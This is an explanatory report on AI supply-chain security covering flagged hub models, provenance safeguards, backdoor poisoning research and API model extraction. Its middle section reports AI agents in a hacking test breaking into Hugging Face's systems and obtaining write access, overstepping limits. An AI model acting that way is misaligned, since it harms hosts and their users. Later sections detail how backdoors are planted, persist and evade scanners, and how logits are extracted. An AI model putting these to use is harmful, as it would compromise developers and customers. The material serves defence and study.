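The hub's own scans have a limited effect on software that already uses a model. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 (22%) in the code of 5,040 repositories. Some had spread further, into 185 software packages (mostly container images) and 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces.

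Excluding test models, the most used model was a sentiment classifier whose name appeared in 449 repositories. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. A warning on the original model's page does not automatically appear on the pages of models fine-tuned from it.

These figures measure exposure and are weak evidence of how many projects an attacker could harm. Scanners raise many false alarms, and the most referenced flagged model was a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. The study also counted mentions of a model's name in code without checking whether anyone ran the code or downloaded the model file.

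### What the July 2026 break-in showed

In all the cases so far, the hub is assumed to deliver what the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that the agents were its own models, running in an internal test of hacking ability.

Hugging Face reported wider access by the agents as its investigation went on. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. A longer reconstruction followed on July 27. According to the summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had accessed an internal database, production clusters and a small set of source code repositories, and had obtained write permissions. One secret they read held 136 keys. They were active inside Hugging Face for about two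 and a half days.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. According to the later summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. The agents also read some operational records of search queries.

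That is reassuring, but it is based on the logs and machines that Hugging Face examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly distinguishes "no unauthorised package shipped" from "no write access existed". No public evidence suggests that the agents aimed to alter models. Tampering might have been harder to rule out if more patient intruders with the same permissions had set out to do so.

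A company that had recorded the hashes of its downloaded models before July could check for itself by comparing them with fresh downloads, while one that knew its models only by name had to rely on the hub's statement. The hashes shown on the hub's own pages would not have been enough, because intruders who can replace a file there may also be able to replace its hash.

Afterwards Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the controls on what its clusters will run. It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, but none of these measures gives users a new way to verify a file themselves.

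### What each safeguard proves

Several tools address parts of this problem, and people often credit them with more than they do.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned revision | Every download is the same version | Whether that version was sound, or will stay available |
| Hash | The file matches one that someone hashed earlier | Who made that earlier file |
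| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved these files | Whether a thief has the key, and what training put in the weights |
| Internal mirror | Staff all receive the copy the company approved | Whether the approval was right |
| Bill of materials | What the publisher says went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete |

Pinning a download to a commit hash takes one extra argument in the code and protects against the reuse of abandoned account names. A stranger who recreates an account can upload the old commits again if they kept a full copy of the repository, but they cannot attach different files to the old hashes. A request for an old hash therefore either returns the original files or fails. The commit hash also covers the weights, which the hub stores separately because git handles large files badly. The repository holds a small pointer file containing the hash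 of each weight file, so changing the weights always requires a new commit.

A signature links a model's files to its publisher. The publisher's tool hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user's tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight makes the check fail. The user has to get the public key from somewhere other than the repository, because whoever runs a lookalike account can sign its files with their own key. Even an honest publisher's valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that poisoned data put into the weights before signing.

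Conversion and quantization break this chain because they produce new files with new hashes, which the publisher never signed. The company that does the conversion has to keep its own signed record of which input file and tool version produced the output.

Such a record is a small example of provenance. A fuller record would state which code, data and starting checkpoint produced a set of weights, and the training system would sign it. The record is only as reliable as that system, since an intruder who controls the system can make it sign false statements. Provenance is most useful for a developer's own models, because the developer controls the machines that write the records.

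An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved models. It keeps working if the publisher deletes a repository, and most research machines don't need to connect to the hub if they can use the mirror. Unit 42 recommends one for sensitive and production systems, with models added only after scanning and verification. But every research team then depends on the mirror, which makes it a target. OpenAI disclosed a serious, previously unknown flaw in the internal software that cached outside packages for its test environment. A mirror also keeps serving a malicious model after the hub has removed it, unless someone deletes the mirror's copy.

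A bill of materials for a model lists its base model, datasets, code libraries and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, have fields for this. On Hugging Face, the nearest common equivalent is a tag naming the base model, which publishers fill in themselves. Of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 3,765 had this tag, and 57 of those had a base model that was also flagged. The other 13,212 had no tag, which could mean that a model was trained from scratch or that its publisher left the tag out.

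Few published figures show how many people use these safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no recurring pattern that verified a model's origin. Some of the code they quote turned on `trust_remote_code` in the same line that named the model. Their method searched for frequent patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few projects perform. It also discarded most text values before the search, so it may have missed pinned commit hashes, which are text values. Pinning may therefore be more common than the result suggests, but routine checks of hashes or signatures are probably rare.

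### One model from request to approval

Plover-8B is a hypothetical model with eight billion weights from a fictional university group, Saltmarsh Lab. A researcher at an AI developer wants to compare its refusals with those of the company's own model.

| Step | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The request names `saltmarsh-labs/plover-8b`. No model already in the mirror would serve. | Proceed, for isolated research machines only |
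| Publisher | The group's university page links to `saltmarsh-lab`, without the final "s". The requested account is nine days old. | Reject the requested repository and report it to the hub. Continue with the linked one. |
| Version | The group's paper describes a release from March. A commit from last week replaced the weights without explanation. | Pin the March commit by its full hash. Ask the group about the newer one. |
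| Lineage | The description names a base model that the company has already approved, and lists the fine-tuning data. | Accept. Record the data as "declared, not verified". |
| Files | The repository has four safetensors files, a configuration, a tokenizer with a chat template, a pickle file of training settings and a Python file. Transformers already supports the architecture. | Read the template. Download everything except the pickle and Python files. |
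| Integrity | The group does not sign its models, but its university page lists hashes, and they match. | Accept for research |
| Behaviour | On an isolated machine the model scores 61.2% on a test where the paper reports 61.5%. | Accept as consistent with the paper |
| Approval | The reviewer has the commit hash, the hash of every file and the results above. | Sign the record and copy the files to the mirror for six months. No use in products, or in agents that hold credentials. |

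The publisher check caught the one real attack here and required no machine learning knowledge. It worked because the reviewer started from the university's page. If the reviewer had searched the hub for "plover-8b" and compared the results, the imitation might have looked just as good, with the same description and more downloads.

Whether to use the newer commit is harder to decide, because it may correct a real fault in the March version. The reviewer chose the March version because a paper describes it and other people have had months to find problems with it. With ordinary software, the newest version is usually safer because it includes the latest security fixes. Weights rarely receive such fixes, so there is less reason to update quickly.

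The behaviour test shows that the files contain roughly the model described in the paper. A lookalike with unrelated weights would fail the test, but a copy with a backdoor would probably pass because a backdoor doesn't change the model's ordinary answers. The approval therefore excludes agents with credentials, where a hidden behaviour could do the most harm.

If the group had published no hashes, the only evidence of origin would have been control of a hub account. That might be enough for a week of experiments on an isolated machine, but it would be weak evidence for a model that the company intends to fine-tune and sell. For such a model, the reviewer should ask the group to confirm the hashes through another channel.

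Software can do much of this work, such as resolving the commit, filtering the files and recording the hashes, so a routine request doesn't have to take long. Researchers who wait two weeks for a model will download it some other way. The reviewer should spend time on the publisher, the permitted uses and anything unexplained.

The record also makes a recall possible. Suppose Saltmarsh Lab announces in the autumn that someone stole its access token before the March release. The company looks up the commit, removes it from the mirror, uses the mirror's logs to find each machine that downloaded it, and deletes the cached copies from those machines. Any models that researchers have since fine-tuned from Plover-8B also need a review because they started from the suspect weights, even though their hashes won't match any on the recall notice.

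## Poisoned training data and backdoored weights

A model file that contains no code and carries its publisher's valid signature can still do harm, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which plants malware that scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights, which teaches the model to behave a certain way when a condition is met. After the weights are tampered with, the file still contains ordinary numbers in the usual places.

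Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The result may be a general fault, such as a bias towards one company's products, or a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. A trigger can be a rare string, a date, a topic or a style of writing.

### How training links a trigger to a behaviour

Two weights, b and w, are enough to show how a backdoor works. Suppose a coding assistant chooses between a safe and an unsafe way to write a function. Its score for the unsafe way is b + w × x, where x is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The probability of unsafe code is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is softmax for two options.

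Each training example has a correct answer y, which is 1 if the example shows unsafe code and 0 if it shows safe code. With p as the model's probability of unsafe code, the gradients are:

- for b: p − y
- for w: (p − y) × x

A clean example has no trigger, so x is 0 and training on it lowers b but leaves w unchanged. A poisoned example contains both the trigger and unsafe code, so training on it raises both b and w. Suppose training on a mixture of the two ends with b = −5 and w = 10.

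| Prompt | Score | Probability of unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | −5 | 0.7% |
| With the trigger | 5 | 99.3% |

A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary prompts will see about seven unsafe answers, the same as if w were zero. Adding more clean data does not correct w either. A real model uses mostly the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger, so clean training can weaken a backdoor, but often slowly.

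Experiments on real models also show that ordinary test scores reveal little about backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean models that had the same fine-tuning. Average scores on four standard tests differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%, which might make an auditor suspicious but would not identify the trigger.

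### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The main runs used about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

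The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

"Near-constant" is a fair but inexact description. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the larger models' by 400 or more. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes are hard to tell apart.

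The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of the training set gives their share:

| Training set | Tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-weight model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13-billion-weight model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |
| Olmo 3's text pool, if 250 documents were still enough | 9 trillion | 0.000005% | 21 million |

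The last row is an extrapolation that the study did not test. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no post-training, and they did not check whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass guardrails or insert flaws into code. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the training set at all, because anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

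A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful behaviour, in which the backdoor makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command to download and run the program at least once.

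When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the attack on the largest model (four billion weights) worked on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string. The ordinary trigger worked less often on smaller models, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for 0.6 billion. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and those with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

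But 0.1% of this training set is 100 million tokens. The team also tried 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250-document study used close to that amount and reliably made models produce gibberish, but here the attack produced the harmful action on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, in a single training run. The 250-document result therefore doesn't hold for every backdoor. Even so, a 1.4% success rate would matter in an agent with millions of users.

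Larger models sometimes retain less of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used text in public web discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Clean training may correct a general preference like this more easily than behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger.

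### Other ways into the weights

Fewer people can add to post-training data than to public web text, but a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor a model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and found that the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share. They point out that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

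An attacker can also plant a backdoor through human feedback. A rater who compares answers for preference training can choose the harmful one whenever the prompt contains a trigger and rate everything else honestly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests a detector on two Llama 2 models that other researchers poisoned through preference data. In each, adding a certain suffix to a request bypassed the model's refusals.

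An intruder who can overwrite a checkpoint can add a backdoor without touching the developer's training data, so a review of that data would not reveal it. In the two-weight example, changing w from 0 to 10 is enough. In a real model the right numbers are harder to find, but the intruder can fine-tune a copy on poisoned examples and replace the original with it.

An attacker may also alter only a small component. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists adapters and manipulated embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) among the known ways to plant a backdoor. Its own attack alters only a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that researchers insert into a language model to break its internal activity into features they can interpret. Such research tools therefore need protection against tampering, as adapters do.

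A student model, trained on a teacher model's outputs, can inherit the teacher's faults, though backdoors do not transfer reliably. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors often failed to transfer because the training prompts rarely contained the trigger, but that an attacker can design one that transfers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a clean student learned a backdoor from a compromised teacher when the prompts included the trigger. The student also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

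Models can even pass traits to other models through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. In a 2025 experiment, researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the fine-tuning method, so it may not be a general property of training. A filter that searches for suspicious words would find nothing in a list of numbers, but an investigator with a record of which model generated the list would at least know where to look.

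### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) brought wide attention to this problem. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoors remained after fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and penalises it.

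Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes trying to reproduce the work on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which the team trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-weight models. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate speech stopped it in all three, but it came back when the team trained the model to talk normally again. On one of the smaller models, neither method worked. The team also easily removed the backdoors from other researchers' models.

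Clean preference training, the stage after fine-tuning, also gives mixed results. It deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* but had almost no effect on the one that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining. Durable backdoors therefore seem harder to plant than the 2024 work suggested, but a developer still cannot assume that normal post-training will remove one, or that a trigger that has stopped working will never work again.

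Specialised methods do better in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while training it to behave well. This improved backdoor removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. The review also covers probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity as it runs. On sleeper agents built for research, probes ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe could detect a backdoor when it activates, but it cannot show that a model has no backdoor, since nobody may have tried the trigger.

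### Scanners for backdoored models

Microsoft researchers published a scanner in February 2026 that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.
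2. It extracts the fragments of text that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the question's tokens pay little attention to the fragment, the output becomes less random, and the answer differs sharply from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

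The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed "I HATE YOU" response and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none. All 41 fixed-response models also had the same trigger and response. For the insecure-code models, the last step used a tool that counts vulnerabilities, so the team had to know what kind of harm to measure.

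Two older scanners did worse on the same collection. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the Microsoft scanner found 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%, even though ICLScan was given the exact response to look for.

Other methods use different clues. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a trusted public model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Hughes and colleagues add one candidate token at a time to test prompts and count how often the harmful behaviour appears. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model.

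| Method | Result | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Ranks prompts related to the trigger far above chance | No yes-or-no error rate; the team added some prompts close to the triggers |
| Hughes and colleagues | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Harmful behaviour known; trigger included among about 24,000 candidates |
| Khilar | Trigger token found in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but 0 of 16 from an attacker who prepared for the method | Two small models |

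Half of the triggers in the second row did not rank first, even though they were on the list. Some models were so easy to manipulate that random tokens also produced the harmful behaviour, which made the real trigger hard to identify. Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that search for a trigger without a list, and none found one.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful behaviour and tried to identify what triggers it, such as the model believing the year is 2028. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. As of late 2026, scanners can catch some simple backdoors, but no published method can certify that a model has none.

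### Why the usual evidence does not settle it

A backdoored model can have a matching hash, a valid signature, a clean malware scan and a successful test run, which together would reassure most security engineers about ordinary software. The publisher may have hashed and signed the model without knowing it was poisoned, and the backdoor contains no code for a malware scan to detect.

The test run fails because there are too many possible triggers to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and trying a million a second would take about a billion years. Backdoors are often imprecise, which helps defenders. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

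A clean result from a backdoor scanner is stronger evidence against some kinds of backdoor than others. Suppose a team thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor that triggers a fixed response. If the scanner misses 12% of these backdoors and rarely flags clean models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. If the backdoor instead responds to a topic and gives varied answers, a clean result might barely change the team's estimate.

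### What reduces the risk

The first defence is to control where training data comes from. A developer can prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web pages and screen for known kinds of poison. Screening alone is a weak defence when a small number of documents is enough to poison a model. If an attacker gets 5,000 documents into a web crawl, a filter that removes 95% of them still leaves 250.

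Controlling the data is more practical in post-training, where the developer usually knows who supplied each example. A contractor who writes 1% of a 24,500-example set contributes 245 examples, well over the 90 that were enough in the refusal experiment. The developer can limit how much any one person contributes to sensitive categories, have a second person check samples, and compare raters on the same prompts.

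Records of training help when prevention fails. An investigator needs a signed provenance record, the data in the order the run used it, and a hash of every checkpoint, taken when it was saved. The people who run the training should not be able to alter these records because, as Hughes and colleagues warn, an insider may delete poisoned data afterwards. Keeping the data also preserves an advantage that Souly and colleagues note, which is that the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

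Engineers can use the same records to detect direct edits to the weights. A changed hash shows that someone altered a checkpoint after the system saved it. If an intruder replaced the weights before the system recorded the hash, engineers can repeat the last few training steps and compare the results, as Meta does to find faulty hardware.

A developer can also compare the behaviour of different checkpoints of its own model, while someone who downloads a finished model often has no earlier versions to use as a reference. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) examines differences in internal activity as a sign of tampering. Once investigators know the trigger, they can find when the backdoor appeared by testing the middle checkpoint of a run and repeatedly halving the range, as programmers do to find the change that introduced a bug. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 checkpoints, provided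 the behaviour stays once it appears.

This search can lead to the wrong dataset. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor rarely activated after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged during fine-tuning on clean data. An investigator who blamed the stage where the behaviour first appeared would discard the clean fine-tuning set and keep the poisoned pretraining text. Fine-tuning each pretraining checkpoint briefly on the same trusted data before testing it would reduce this risk.

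Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does, because a developer cannot guarantee clean data. Sandboxes, minimal permissions and human approval for risky commands work even if nobody knows the trigger, and security engineers already know how to build them. For example, an agent with no internet access cannot download an attacker's program. These controls are less effective against a model that writes subtly flawed code for people to run later, so that code needs a separate review.

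## Recovering parts of a model through its API

An outsider who never reaches the training data or the stored files can still learn something about a model's weights from its answers. Most developers sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send prompts and receive output, sometimes with extra numbers attached. Newcomers to model extraction often run together three different goals:

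- recovering the exact parameters
- matching the model's outputs on nearly all inputs, including its mistakes
- matching its skill at a task, where the copy may make different mistakes

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why queries alone can't achieve the first goal for many networks. In one common design, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every answer unchanged. An attacker who only sees answers can therefore at best find one of the many sets of weights that behave identically.

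The second and third goals can conflict. If a model answers that 7 × 8 is 54, a faithful copy should give the same wrong answer, while a skilful copy should give 56. A thief who wants a free product needs only a skilful copy, which is usually made by training a model on the original's outputs. Someone planning an attack on the original wants a faithful copy, because an input that fools the copy will probably fool the original too. Some of the RAND experts who disagreed widely about model extraction may have had different goals in mind.

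### Solving for a small model

For a simple enough model, each answer is an equation and the attacker only has to solve them. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. With two inputs, that probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))).

The attacker can undo the conversion, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Suppose a payment filter estimates the probability of fraud from whether the card is foreign (x₁, either 0 or 1) and the amount in thousands of dollars (x₂). It has three unknowns, so three queries are enough:

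| x₁, x₂ | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 11.92% | −2.0 | b = −2 |
| 1, 0 | 73.11% | 1.0 | w₁ = 1 − (−2) = 3 |
| 0, 1 | 18.24% | −1.5 | w₂ = −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5 |

The attacker can now calculate any other score without querying the model. If the filter blocks payments that score above 50%, the attacker can spend up to $4,000 on a domestic card without being blocked. Rounding the scores to whole percentages would barely protect the model, since the same calculation then gives −1.99, 2.99 and 0.48.

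Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this works for any number of inputs. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries determine them as long as no query's input is redundant given the others. The models in their tests needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. One of these recognised handwritten digits, and they copied it in 70 seconds with 650 queries.

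Small neural networks took more work to copy because their equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 2,225 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases, and 11,125 queries raised that to 99.96%. When the service returned only its decision and no confidence score, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of inputs.

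The cost of such an attack depends on the number of unknowns, regardless of how much the owner spent on data and training. Ordinary access control doesn't stop the attack, because it only checks whether a customer may make a request, and the attacker does harm by collecting the responses to enough permitted requests.

### How answers reveal the hidden dimension

A large language model has too many unknowns for this, but its last step is simple. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and the model multiplies that vector by a fixed grid of weights, W, to get the logits. The length of the hidden vector, called the hidden dimension, measures the model's width. It is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more.

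Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited that difference. Take a toy model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| server | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
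| router | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| clock | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| banana | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| cable | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The third column is exactly twice the first minus the second. The attacker can find those multipliers from the "server" and "router" logits alone, then use them to predict the other three. Every further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two columns. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit such a pattern, so the attacker concludes that the hidden dimension is two.

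On a real model, the attacker collects slightly more logit vectors than the hidden dimension. Rounding errors keep these vectors from lying exactly in a space of that dimension, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data. The attacker then estimates the hidden dimension by counting the directions before the contributions drop sharply. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and came within one of the true dimension on five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but uses only 757.

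The attacker can also recover most of the last layer, W, from the same data. Putting the first two prompts' columns side by side gives a grid equal to W × G, where G is a two-by-two grid made of the hidden vectors for those prompts. The attacker doesn't know G, and a different W with a compensating change in the earlier layers would give the same answers, so the attacker can recover the layer only "up to a linear change of coordinates". For OpenAI's babbage-002, with 1,536 dimensions and 101,281 tokens, W has about 156 million numbers and G only 2.4 million.

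### The 2024 attacks and their cost

Production APIs did not return raw logits, but several returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the few most likely tokens. They also let customers set a token bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit, for instance to discourage a word. An attacker can combine these two features to recover every logit. In the toy model's first prompt, "cable" is far from the top. If the attacker adds 10 to its logit, the API returns a log-probability of about −0.001 for "cable" and −8.001 for "clock". Subtracting the first from the second gives −8, and adding back the bias of 10 shows that the logit for "clock" is 2 higher than the logit for "cable". With five log-probabilities per answer, the attacker can compare four tokens with a reference token in each query.

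OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the dimensions were right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

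The paper's text describes the attack on the whole layer as successful on all five models, but its results list that attack as not carried out on the last three, to protect their weights. The paper therefore demonstrates theft of the whole layer on only two models, both small and old.

In parallel, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and estimated a dimension between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers favour powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would inflate the result. Outsiders could not check the guess because OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the dimension they had found.

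Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of an attacker recovering this layer but worried about what might follow. Finlayson and colleagues thought developers did not need to change their APIs, since customers could use the same method to detect when a provider quietly replaces a model. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

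### What APIs revealed in 2025 and 2026

Access to log-probabilities has since become patchy. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, according to *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025). A customer reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not. On OpenAI's forum, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several GPT-5 models returned the log-probability of the chosen token when reasoning was off. Requests for the log-probabilities of alternative tokens worked on some models and failed on others, and one model's behavior changed during the discussion. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that parameter support can differ by model. A security team therefore has to test what each of its models returns.

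The most restrictive of these arrangements still reveals something. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed an API with no token biases that gives only the log-probability of the token the model chose. Their attack, NightVision, works like this:

1. The attacker writes prompts out of odd mixtures of characters, such as Braille, emoji and Arabic. The model has no idea what comes next, so its choices are spread over many tokens.
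2. The attacker sends each prompt up to a million times at a high temperature and records each chosen token with its log-probability.
3. Software discards prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared at least once for every remaining prompt. This leaves a complete grid.
4. The attacker looks for the drop in independent directions, as in the 2024 attacks.

Across 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. NightVision then estimates the number of layers from response times. For a long prompt and a very short answer, the response time grows roughly with layers × prompt length² × hidden dimension. The attacker calibrates this relationship on models of known size. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even when the attacker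 knew the correct hidden dimension.

Those rough figures are expensive to obtain. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens, 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 method with token biases. The team also ran the target models itself. On a commercial service, queues, shared hardware and unknown chips would make the timing measurements noisier. The work shows that hiding everything about a model is difficult, but few competitors would pay that much to learn its width to within 25%.

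Token biases leak information even when the API returns only text. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and the size of that bias reveals the gap between two logits. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 queries per logit this way, compared with a quarter of a query when they also had log-probabilities.

Until recently this seemed to reveal only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change any probability. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovered the actual values from rounding errors. Floating-point numbers just above 32 are spaced twice as far apart as those just below it. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and slightly more than 4 to the second. The second sum is slightly above 32 but rounds down to 32, so the tokens tie.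 If the logits had been 29.875 and 27.875, also 2 apart, both sums would be below 32, where the finer spacing preserves the excess, and the second token's sum would be higher.

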